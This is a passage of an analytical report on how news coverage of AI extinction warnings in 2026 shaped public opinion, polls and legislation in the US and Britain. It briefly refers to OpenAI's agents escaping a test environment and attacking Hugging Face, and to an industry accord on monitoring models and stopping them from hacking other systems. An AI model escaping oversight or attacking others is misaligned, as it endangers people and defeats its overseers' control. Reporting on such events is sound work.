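To weigh a speaker's possible motives, readers need to know the speaker's current and recent employers, any shares they hold and who funds their organisation. One sentence is usually enough. A report on Coxon could have added that he left before he owned any Anthropic shares but still has shares in OpenAI. This would have weakened the claim that he was marketing Anthropic and told readers about a stake that few of them knew of. Townhall also reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme backed by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. The scholarship suggests an early link with people who worry about AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid him to resign.

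For reporters, the relevant facts are who pays them and whether the funder has an interest in the story. Townhall alleges that *Time* failed to disclose that two of the three journalists who wrote its "AI Tipping Point" cover story had Tarbell affiliations, but concedes that such ties don't make the concerns unfounded. Under principles published by the American Press Institute, news organisations should keep editorial control, refuse funders any review before publication, and take particular care when a funder has an interest in related policy. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

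A list of donors on Tarbell's website is of little use to someone reading an article on another site. It also doesn't show conflicts that depend on whom the article quotes or covers. The amuse newsletter points out that two of the fellows who wrote about Nvidia quoted the same expert, whose foundation shares two major funders with Tarbell. It adds that Tarbell refuses money from leading AI laboratories but accepts it from philanthropists who invested in Anthropic. An article by a Tarbell fellow about one of Anthropic's opponents should mention the funders' link to Anthropic near the top, so that readers see it before deciding how far to trust the reporter's choice of speakers.

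Disclosure can also be brief and good-humoured. In his column on AI doom, O'Connell told readers that Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors whose books it had used, then continued his argument.

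## Effects on what the public believes

The fourth premise is that AI coverage as a whole leaves the public with a poorer understanding of AI risk than it would have if outlets chose different speakers and claims. Researchers have found that news coverage helps make people aware of AI, and that frightening headlines raise concern about extinction, at least immediately afterwards. They have found little sign that such headlines make people care less about present harms. Few have measured the effect on understanding, which is what the premise is about.

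### Four kinds of effect

News coverage of AI risk can change a reader's awareness, concern, factual understanding, or support for a policy. Suppose a woman reads that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. She may learn for the first time that such agents exist, and she may worry more about AI. If the article explains how the agents got out, she may understand the facts better. She may also decide that outsiders should test AI models before release.

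Any of these can change without the others. The woman could become more worried while wrongly believing that the agents had tried to kill people. She could also support outside testing without worrying at all, because she thinks every powerful product needs it. The message-testing firm Engagious found something similar in its first round of research on AI, reported in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Respondents backed six measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Engagious was testing arguments for regulation, which may have raised overall support, but the lack of a link with worry is still informative.

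How worried people are about AI is a poor measure of how well they understand it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, finds that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more worried about certain risks.

### Dutch readers and ChatGPT in 2023

The most detailed evidence on ordinary news reading comes from the Netherlands. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for a "moral panic" about ChatGPT, a period of intense and mostly negative discussion that exaggerates a threat. They collected 2,056 articles on ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news titles published between January and October 2023. Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times. The usable sample shrank from 1,212 people in the first survey to 750 in the last.

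The team estimated how much ChatGPT coverage each panel member had probably seen. Members had reported at the start how many days a week they read each news outlet. For each round, the researchers multiplied those days by the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet had published in the previous four weeks, then added up the results. For example, if a newspaper published 10 articles and a news site published 30, someone who read the newspaper five days a week and the site two days a week would score 5 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 110. The team then took the logarithm of each score so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate the results.

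To estimate the effect of tone, the researchers also multiplied by a measure of how negative or positive each outlet's coverage of ChatGPT was. Software translated the sentences that mentioned ChatGPT into English and rated each as negative, neutral or positive. Its ratings of 100 sentences agreed fairly well with a human coder's (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.78).

The share of the panel that had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. People whose usual news outlets wrote more about it learned of it sooner. The team's model predicted that 54% of people whose exposure to this coverage was one standard deviation above average would learn of ChatGPT between one round and the next, compared with 45% of people one standard deviation below. The comparison accounted for differences in age, gender, education, digital skills, optimism about technology,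 and use of television news and social media.

Exposure to news coverage did not measurably change what people thought of ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the panel's average answer was between 3.3 and 3.6 in every round, which is slightly pessimistic. People who had probably seen more negative coverage did not become more negative than others, and people who had probably seen more strongly worded coverage did not come to expect a larger effect on society.

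The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect of the kind the team measured. A typical difference in exposure to negative news was associated with a change of about 0.01 standard deviations in people's views, and the margin of error allows for at most about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. However, the researchers knew which outlets people usually read but not which articles, so a subscriber who skipped every story about ChatGPT got the same exposure score as one who read them all. Such a rough measure tends to make real effects look smaller.

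This probably matters more for opinions than for awareness. Someone can learn from a single headline that ChatGPT exists, but their opinion of it may depend on which articles they finish. The model also estimated changes since each person's previous answer, so it would miss an influence that had built up earlier.

The panel was also not a random sample, and people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. Being asked about ChatGPT every few months may have made some of them notice it. The largest limitation is that no panic occurred. The tone of the articles showed no overall trend in 2023, and the share of negative sentences fell slightly. Dubèl and his colleagues therefore could not test whether news spreads a panic once one has begun. Their result is good evidence that routine coverage of a new product need not change people's opinions of it, but it is not evidence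 about the weeks in 2026 when newscasts led with stories about the end of humanity.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

In an experiment, researchers know which headlines each participant saw because they assign them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online between February and June 2024 to test the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

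One group of participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

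The table shows how the ratings of people who saw extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. The last column adjusts for the researchers having tested dozens of hypotheses, a few of which would have looked true by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
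| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

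The headlines modestly raised fear of catastrophe, by 0.28 points, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. People in all groups still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Only one result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. This drop was the largest difference in the table, but it was only 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after correction. The third experiment had more participants and did not reproduce it. The article's title is a little stronger than these mixed results support, but the evidence is clearly against a large, consistent distraction effect.

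However, participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate two dangers highly, while a person with ten minutes for the news has to choose between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines immediately after people saw them, which provides little evidence about the effect of several weeks of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of what happens when people treat AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but adds that they don't settle whether talk of extinction shifts funding or regulators' attention.

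### Which messages make people act

Campaigners want people to sign petitions and write to politicians, so they have reason to study how the public responds to warnings. Several recent tests suggest that warning about extinction is a poor way to persuade people to do either.

The largest was a trial in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, summarises the results. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial appears to be *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*,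 which Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of AI panic, discussed that spring in the newsletter listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page.

The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index was probably scaled to it. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people cared about it, and the scores are a better guide to the order of the harms than to the size of the differences. An earlier American test gives the order some support. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tried messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. The team suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and see no connection between an extinction scenario and their own lives.

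The essay on the British trial also compares real events. About 300 people attended a London protest against extinction risk in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is unfair to the protesters, since signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march. But the essay plausibly explains the trial's result by suggesting that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight.

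Both tests took place before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, after which extinction may have seemed less remote. The tests also didn't measure whether people understood the argument about extinction. A person may understand it and still do nothing because no action seems likely to help. A warning with a concrete proposal might mobilise people more than the same warning alone, but the published summaries don't show whether anyone tried that combination.

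Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to this kind of research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. Social Change Lab did seek results that campaigners could use. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab promised to identify at least three to five areas of concern and ways of presenting them that increase people's willingness to take part. That is a reason to check how the lab wrote its messages, but the lab is unlikely to have skewed its result to please the campaigners who talk most about extinction, because the result embarrassed them.

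Other experiments suggest that the form of a message matters as well as its subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who read a story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it more than those that gave statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A news report about one family is therefore likely to raise concern more than one that gives an accident rate, whether or not the family's case is typical.

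King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment with workers managed by an algorithm. Reading expert commentary changed their views on the use of AI in policing, welfare and education, and the change was still visible days later. Sceptics, for example, became more supportive after they read about accuracy and consistency. Having a good or bad experience with the algorithm did not change these views. This counts against the idea that only frightening or personal stories influence the public, at least when people read drier material.

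### Polls before and after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 were far more prominent than anything in these experiments, and several pollsters began surveys within two weeks. To show a change, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after, and many apparent trends are not based on the same question.

Two polls taken eleven months apart can't show whether Americans became more afraid that AI would destroy humanity, because they offered different answers. In the earlier one, by Yahoo/YouGov, 53% thought this somewhat or very likely, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. For the later one, by Politico, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate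 one. Counting all three answers gives 63%, ten points more than in the earlier poll. But someone who sees a moderate risk may still think destruction unlikely, and counting only the two stronger answers gives 37%, which is 16 points less.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A rise measured over three years can't be credited to one month's news. According to Fortune, there was no public backlash against AI when Geoffrey Hinton gave his warning in 2023. The difference between liberals and conservatives is also hard to explain with a simple account of media influence, because both groups lived through the same events. They may have followed different outlets or trusted different speakers.

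Changes in Britain before September were smaller. The share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). By contrast, a Seismic Foundation survey across five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, according to the essay on the British trial. A fall that large is hard to reconcile with the other trends unless the questions or samples differed.

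The Economist/YouGov survey of 18 to 21 September is the closest available measure of opinion that month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern. In the survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But in the Politico poll, taken the same week, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Whether fear of AI looks partisan can therefore depend on the question. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that unease also grew in Britain after the warnings.

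Even if concern rose on an identically worded poll question, that would not show how much of the rise was due to news coverage. In the two weeks after Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, the president dismissed the danger, and the midterm campaign and local fights over data centres continued. Many people also read Coxon's thread directly on X. AI agents had escaped that summer, and people who became more worried after learning of the escapes were responding to the events as much as to how reporters described them.

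LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports on a British poll that asked people directly about the influence of the warnings. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, and most of these had only cut back. Opinium, which ran the poll, concluded that the warnings were changing behaviour. However, people are not always good judges of why they changed a habit. In the King's College London survey that June, 42% said they already deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security. Some people who were already limiting their use may have cited the warnings in September as the reason.

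A researcher could better separate the effects of news coverage from the effects of the events themselves by repeating the Dutch study during a month like September 2026, with records of the articles and broadcasts people saw. If views changed equally among people who saw a lot of coverage and people who saw very little, something other than the coverage probably caused the change.

### Support for policies and knowledge of them

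The argument about the news media depends most on whether people know what anyone could do about AI risk. Polls provide little evidence of that, though they provide much evidence of what the public favours. In the Opinium survey, 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. Support was already high before September. The essay on the British trial cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development.

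People can answer survey questions about AI regulation without having heard of any specific rule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulatory options, first asks people how far they agree that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. This is a reasonable way to measure a general attitude, but a person who answers 7 might want a licensing agency, a ban on deepfakes or only a warning to the companies. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, notes that pollsters have rarely measured which regulatory approaches people prefer when they weigh the drawbacks of each.

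Answers also depend on the options a pollster offers. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. Opinium offered Britons both a pause until stronger safeguards exist, which 37% chose, and a complete stop, which 18% chose. A supporter of a pause in one survey might have picked something stronger or weaker in another. Respondents have to choose the nearest available answer, so "support for a pause" is weak evidence of the policy a person has in mind, though this doesn't prove that people are confused.

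None of these polls or experiments tests whether people can describe a real proposal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, notes that comparatively little work has examined how people revise their beliefs after hearing structured arguments about extinction.

A direct test would measure people's knowledge rather than their opinions. Participants would say in their own words what governments could do about AI, then answer factual questions about an actual bill, such as which companies it covers and what they would have to do. Researchers would give some of them a sweeping warning to read, some an article about the bill, some both and some neither, and repeat the questions a week later. If people who read both learned less about the bill than people who read only the article about it, the warning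 would have interfered with their understanding. If they learned more, perhaps because the warning gave them a reason to pay attention, the effect would be the opposite of what critics claim. Neither result would show how often news audiences see articles like the one about the bill.

The most suggestive evidence so far comes from a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 Americans, conducted on 16–18 September. Respondents generally preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026). Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if China also slows down, which would require some form of agreement, or if the United States has a large enough lead to slow down and stay ahead. The published answers don't show whether respondents had either condition in mind.

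## Effects on legislators and governments

Politicians began talking about AI differently within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation, but neither Congress nor the British Parliament passed an AI safety law in response over the next three months. Most of the bills lawmakers promoted in September 2026 were already in preparation. California, New York and Illinois had meanwhile adopted detailed AI laws without a comparable burst of coverage. These events are only indirect evidence on whether news coverage leaves lawmakers with a poorer understanding of AI risk, because speeches and votes don't directly show what politicians understand.

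### Routes from news to policy

News can inform a politician directly. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the talk show *The View* that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

Politicians can also learn from the news what voters care about. A politician who has read nothing about AI will still notice that it leads the evening news and will expect questions about it. Elections then confirm or correct that impression. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll from the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.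 The question combined the two subjects, so new members of Congress can't tell from it how many voters were thinking about extinction rather than their electricity bills.

The third route is an opening for a proposal that already exists. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a "policy window" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Advocates keep their solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote the day after the resignation that the "AI policy window is open, for now", according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Kingdon did not think the news media opened many windows. He drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. The media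 came up as important in 26% of the interviews, compared with 84% for interest groups and 66% for academics and researchers.

Other researchers have found much more media influence. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006), the Belgian political scientists Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst argued that studies disagreed partly because researchers had measured different things. Coverage tends to have more influence on symbolic activity, such as speeches, parliamentary questions and hearings, than on laws and budgets. A senator can respond to a story with a speech the same afternoon, while a law needs an agreed text, a committee's time, a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Budgets mostly continue those of the year before. On this account, a wave of AI coverage should produce many statements quickly and few laws.

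### What politicians had already planned

The reactions of September 2026 fit that expectation well.

| Reaction | Plans before the resignation | Main reason officials gave | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Revision of a 2023 bill | Severe dangers, such as AI-enabled biological threats | No agreed text |
| US ban on superintelligence and pause in development (Sanders, Casar) | Announced on 3 September | Loss of human control | Introduced on 23 September, not passed |
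| British bill to ban superintelligence (Sobel) | Introduced on 8 September | National security | No government support |
| British call for a treaty (Jones) | A peer had urged a moratorium in February | The researchers' warnings | Government seeking an international agreement in 2027 |
| Trump's dismissal | Already in favour of light regulation | Competition with China, and existing powers | No new federal safety law |
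| White House accord | No public plan | Safety and public trust | Voluntary, with deadlines |

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of the resignation. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described them as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. That was true of Congress as a whole, but several members had full bills. Two dated from July: the Frontier Act, which would require AI developers to undergo audits and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act followed on 9 September, but its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

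WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) covered all three, together with the Sanders and Senate plans. The article is a small counterexample to the idea that alarm crowds out policy detail, because it opened with Coxon's warning and then used it as the peg for a guide to five proposals. (It also misquoted him, replacing "by the end of the decade" with "in a decade".)

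Cruz's position seems to have moved furthest. In 2025 he championed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He has since called the danger "scary as hell", as quoted by Lichtenberg, and worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on federal rules. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would allow the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

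Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stopped by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there would be no committee action before the election. The two parties had not agreed on a text, the House had been due to sit for only four more days before the election, and Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules. These obstacles explain why the talks stopped better than any lack of attention or alarm does.

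Coxon can't have prompted Bernie Sanders's bill either, since Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it five days before Coxon resigned. He may have helped them find supporters, as several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. The bill shows that a policy proposal can be as sweeping as a warning, though it is more detailed than Coxon's half-sentence about a temporary ban. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

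### Trump's dismissal and the accord

President Trump's reaction continued an existing policy. The week before the resignation, his officials had persuaded the other G20 countries to support guidelines for light regulation, and he had told reporters that AI was a contest with China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. On 14 September, he called the danger a hoax and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

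The warnings probably did lead to the White House accord, though through the industry's response to them more than through Coxon himself. On 15 September, three days after Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to a meeting. Two weeks later Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document with the president. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control:

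1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The first layer suggests that the summer's incidents shaped the accord's text more than talk of extinction did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will apply.

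On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The measure was purely symbolic, and it was confusing because a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on all AI. The accord itself is more than symbolic, since hiring an auditor is a real change for a company even if no law requires it. In early December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and promised minimum standards by the end of January, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

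### Britain's slower change

The British bill to ban superintelligence predates Coxon's thread. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September, and Coxon posted on 9 September, London time. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, had called for an international moratorium that February in an article for Transformer, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. ControlAI was quick to use the coverage. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, called the outcry "a prime opportunity" to start work on an international prohibition.

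Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the warnings by writing to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to ask for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. He wrote that "governments must now step in" whether the talk was of the end of humanity or of marketing hype before a share sale, so his argument did not depend on believing Coxon (quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government rejected the bill, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

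At first, ministers kept to their existing policy. On 28 September, a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restated that existing regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use, and mentioned no treaty. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was near a "tipping point". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20. The compact would be built on human control, openness about risks and independent checks.

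The compact uses the route that the 70 lawmakers had recommended, but without the ban they wanted. Burnham cited advice from the government's AI Security Institute and recent conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported him as saying that AI systems able to build their successors had come much closer in recent months. Politicians don't always name everything that influenced them, and the September coverage may have made the subject safer to raise. But the compact came 12 weeks after that coverage and followed several new events, including a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions carried out with AI tools.

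The most detailed proposal of the autumn was *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, such as the lack of any duty to report incidents. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, it recommended a regulator that could pause risky training and require independent checks of companies' safety claims. Former employees of AI companies had told the committee about the commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from speaking out. An insider can tell MPs more in a hearing than in a television interview, because the MPs can ask follow-up questions for an hour. They can then recommend changes to the law.

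### The state laws that came first

Three American states have passed laws in response to worries about advanced AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed that December. From January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

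SB 53 made national news when Newsom signed it, and the RAISE Act did when a political group funded by technology investors campaigned against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Both received far less coverage than AI did during the week in September 2026 when it led the evening newscasts, so detailed laws can pass without that much general coverage. These cases don't show that less coverage makes laws easier to pass, because a state legislature controlled by one party faces fewer obstacles than Congress does.

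The best comparison is between two California bills by the same author. SB 1047 set off a national dispute in 2024 and was vetoed. SB 53 caused less controversy and became law exactly a year after the veto. Dramatic coverage may have hurt SB 1047, but the bills also differed in content. SB 53 left out the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down and the broad exposure to lawsuits, so companies had less to oppose. The dispute may even have helped SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise on what a better law would contain, and SB 53 drew on their report.

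State legislators also addressed the large dangers that warnings are about. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The subject had reached the public through talk of extinction in 2023, and the drafters of SB 53 gave it a threshold that a court can apply.

### Whether alarm helps or divides

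Campaigners hope that alarm opens the way for detailed policy, and some evidence supports them. In mid-September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. In the weeks before the midterms, Senator Mark Warner and two other Democrats introduced a bill on managing AI risk (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*), and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because of public interest and pressure from new state laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

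Others fear that alarm turns AI risk into a partisan dispute and rewards symbolic gestures, and there is evidence for this too. Even while negotiating, Cruz shared posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with liberal non-profits. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also shared such posts. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) criticized newscasts for offering "forecasts, not facts". Many Democrats began to describe AI as something they would deal with after winning Congress.

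The division was far from complete. The Republican senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax", though he wanted industry to take the lead. Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each have sponsors from both parties. The signatories of the British letter came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

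Much of the disagreement in Congress is also about substance. The Frontier Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, and the senators considered something similar. Cantwell and some safety campaigners oppose this if the federal standard is weak. The dispute also matters for the third premise, because a federal law rushed through after a frightening month could replace the detailed rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 with vaguer ones.

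A bill on data centres moved faster. Senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act that same September to change federal permits and protect households from higher electricity costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring. The vote suggests that Congress can make time for a bill connected with AI when enough members of both parties want its provisions.

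Democrats won both chambers in November, but their majority has not settled what form an AI law would take. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House committee on AI to protect their own authority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Three months is also too short to judge whether the events of September 2026 influenced legislation. SB 53 became law a year after its predecessor was vetoed, so a federal law influenced by those events might not appear until late 2027.

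### Where lawmakers learn about AI

Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That is probably too strong. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes that Senate Democrats had formed a working group in 2023 and invited technology leaders to advise it. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also testified to a Senate subcommittee that July. But only a few members attend a hearing, so Silverman may be right about the rest.

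Accounts of individual politicians show a mixture of sources. Cruz mentioned Coxon's thread and a conversation with Elon Musk, on Cruz's own podcast, about the odds that AI destroys humanity. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing with experts. ControlAI had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices. Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These politicians learned much from the same company leaders whom reporters like to quote, so better selection by the news media would only partly change what they hear.

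A dramatic warning can reach a politician without persuading or informing them. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because "it would be a waste" to have their own staff study the subject at length.

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some messages told a story and others offered expert information. Legislators engaged with the two about equally, and with both more than with a plain introduction to the organisation sending the emails. Opening an email or following a link does not show that a legislator understands a bill, but the result suggests that legislators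 will look at technical material without a frightening story to prompt them.
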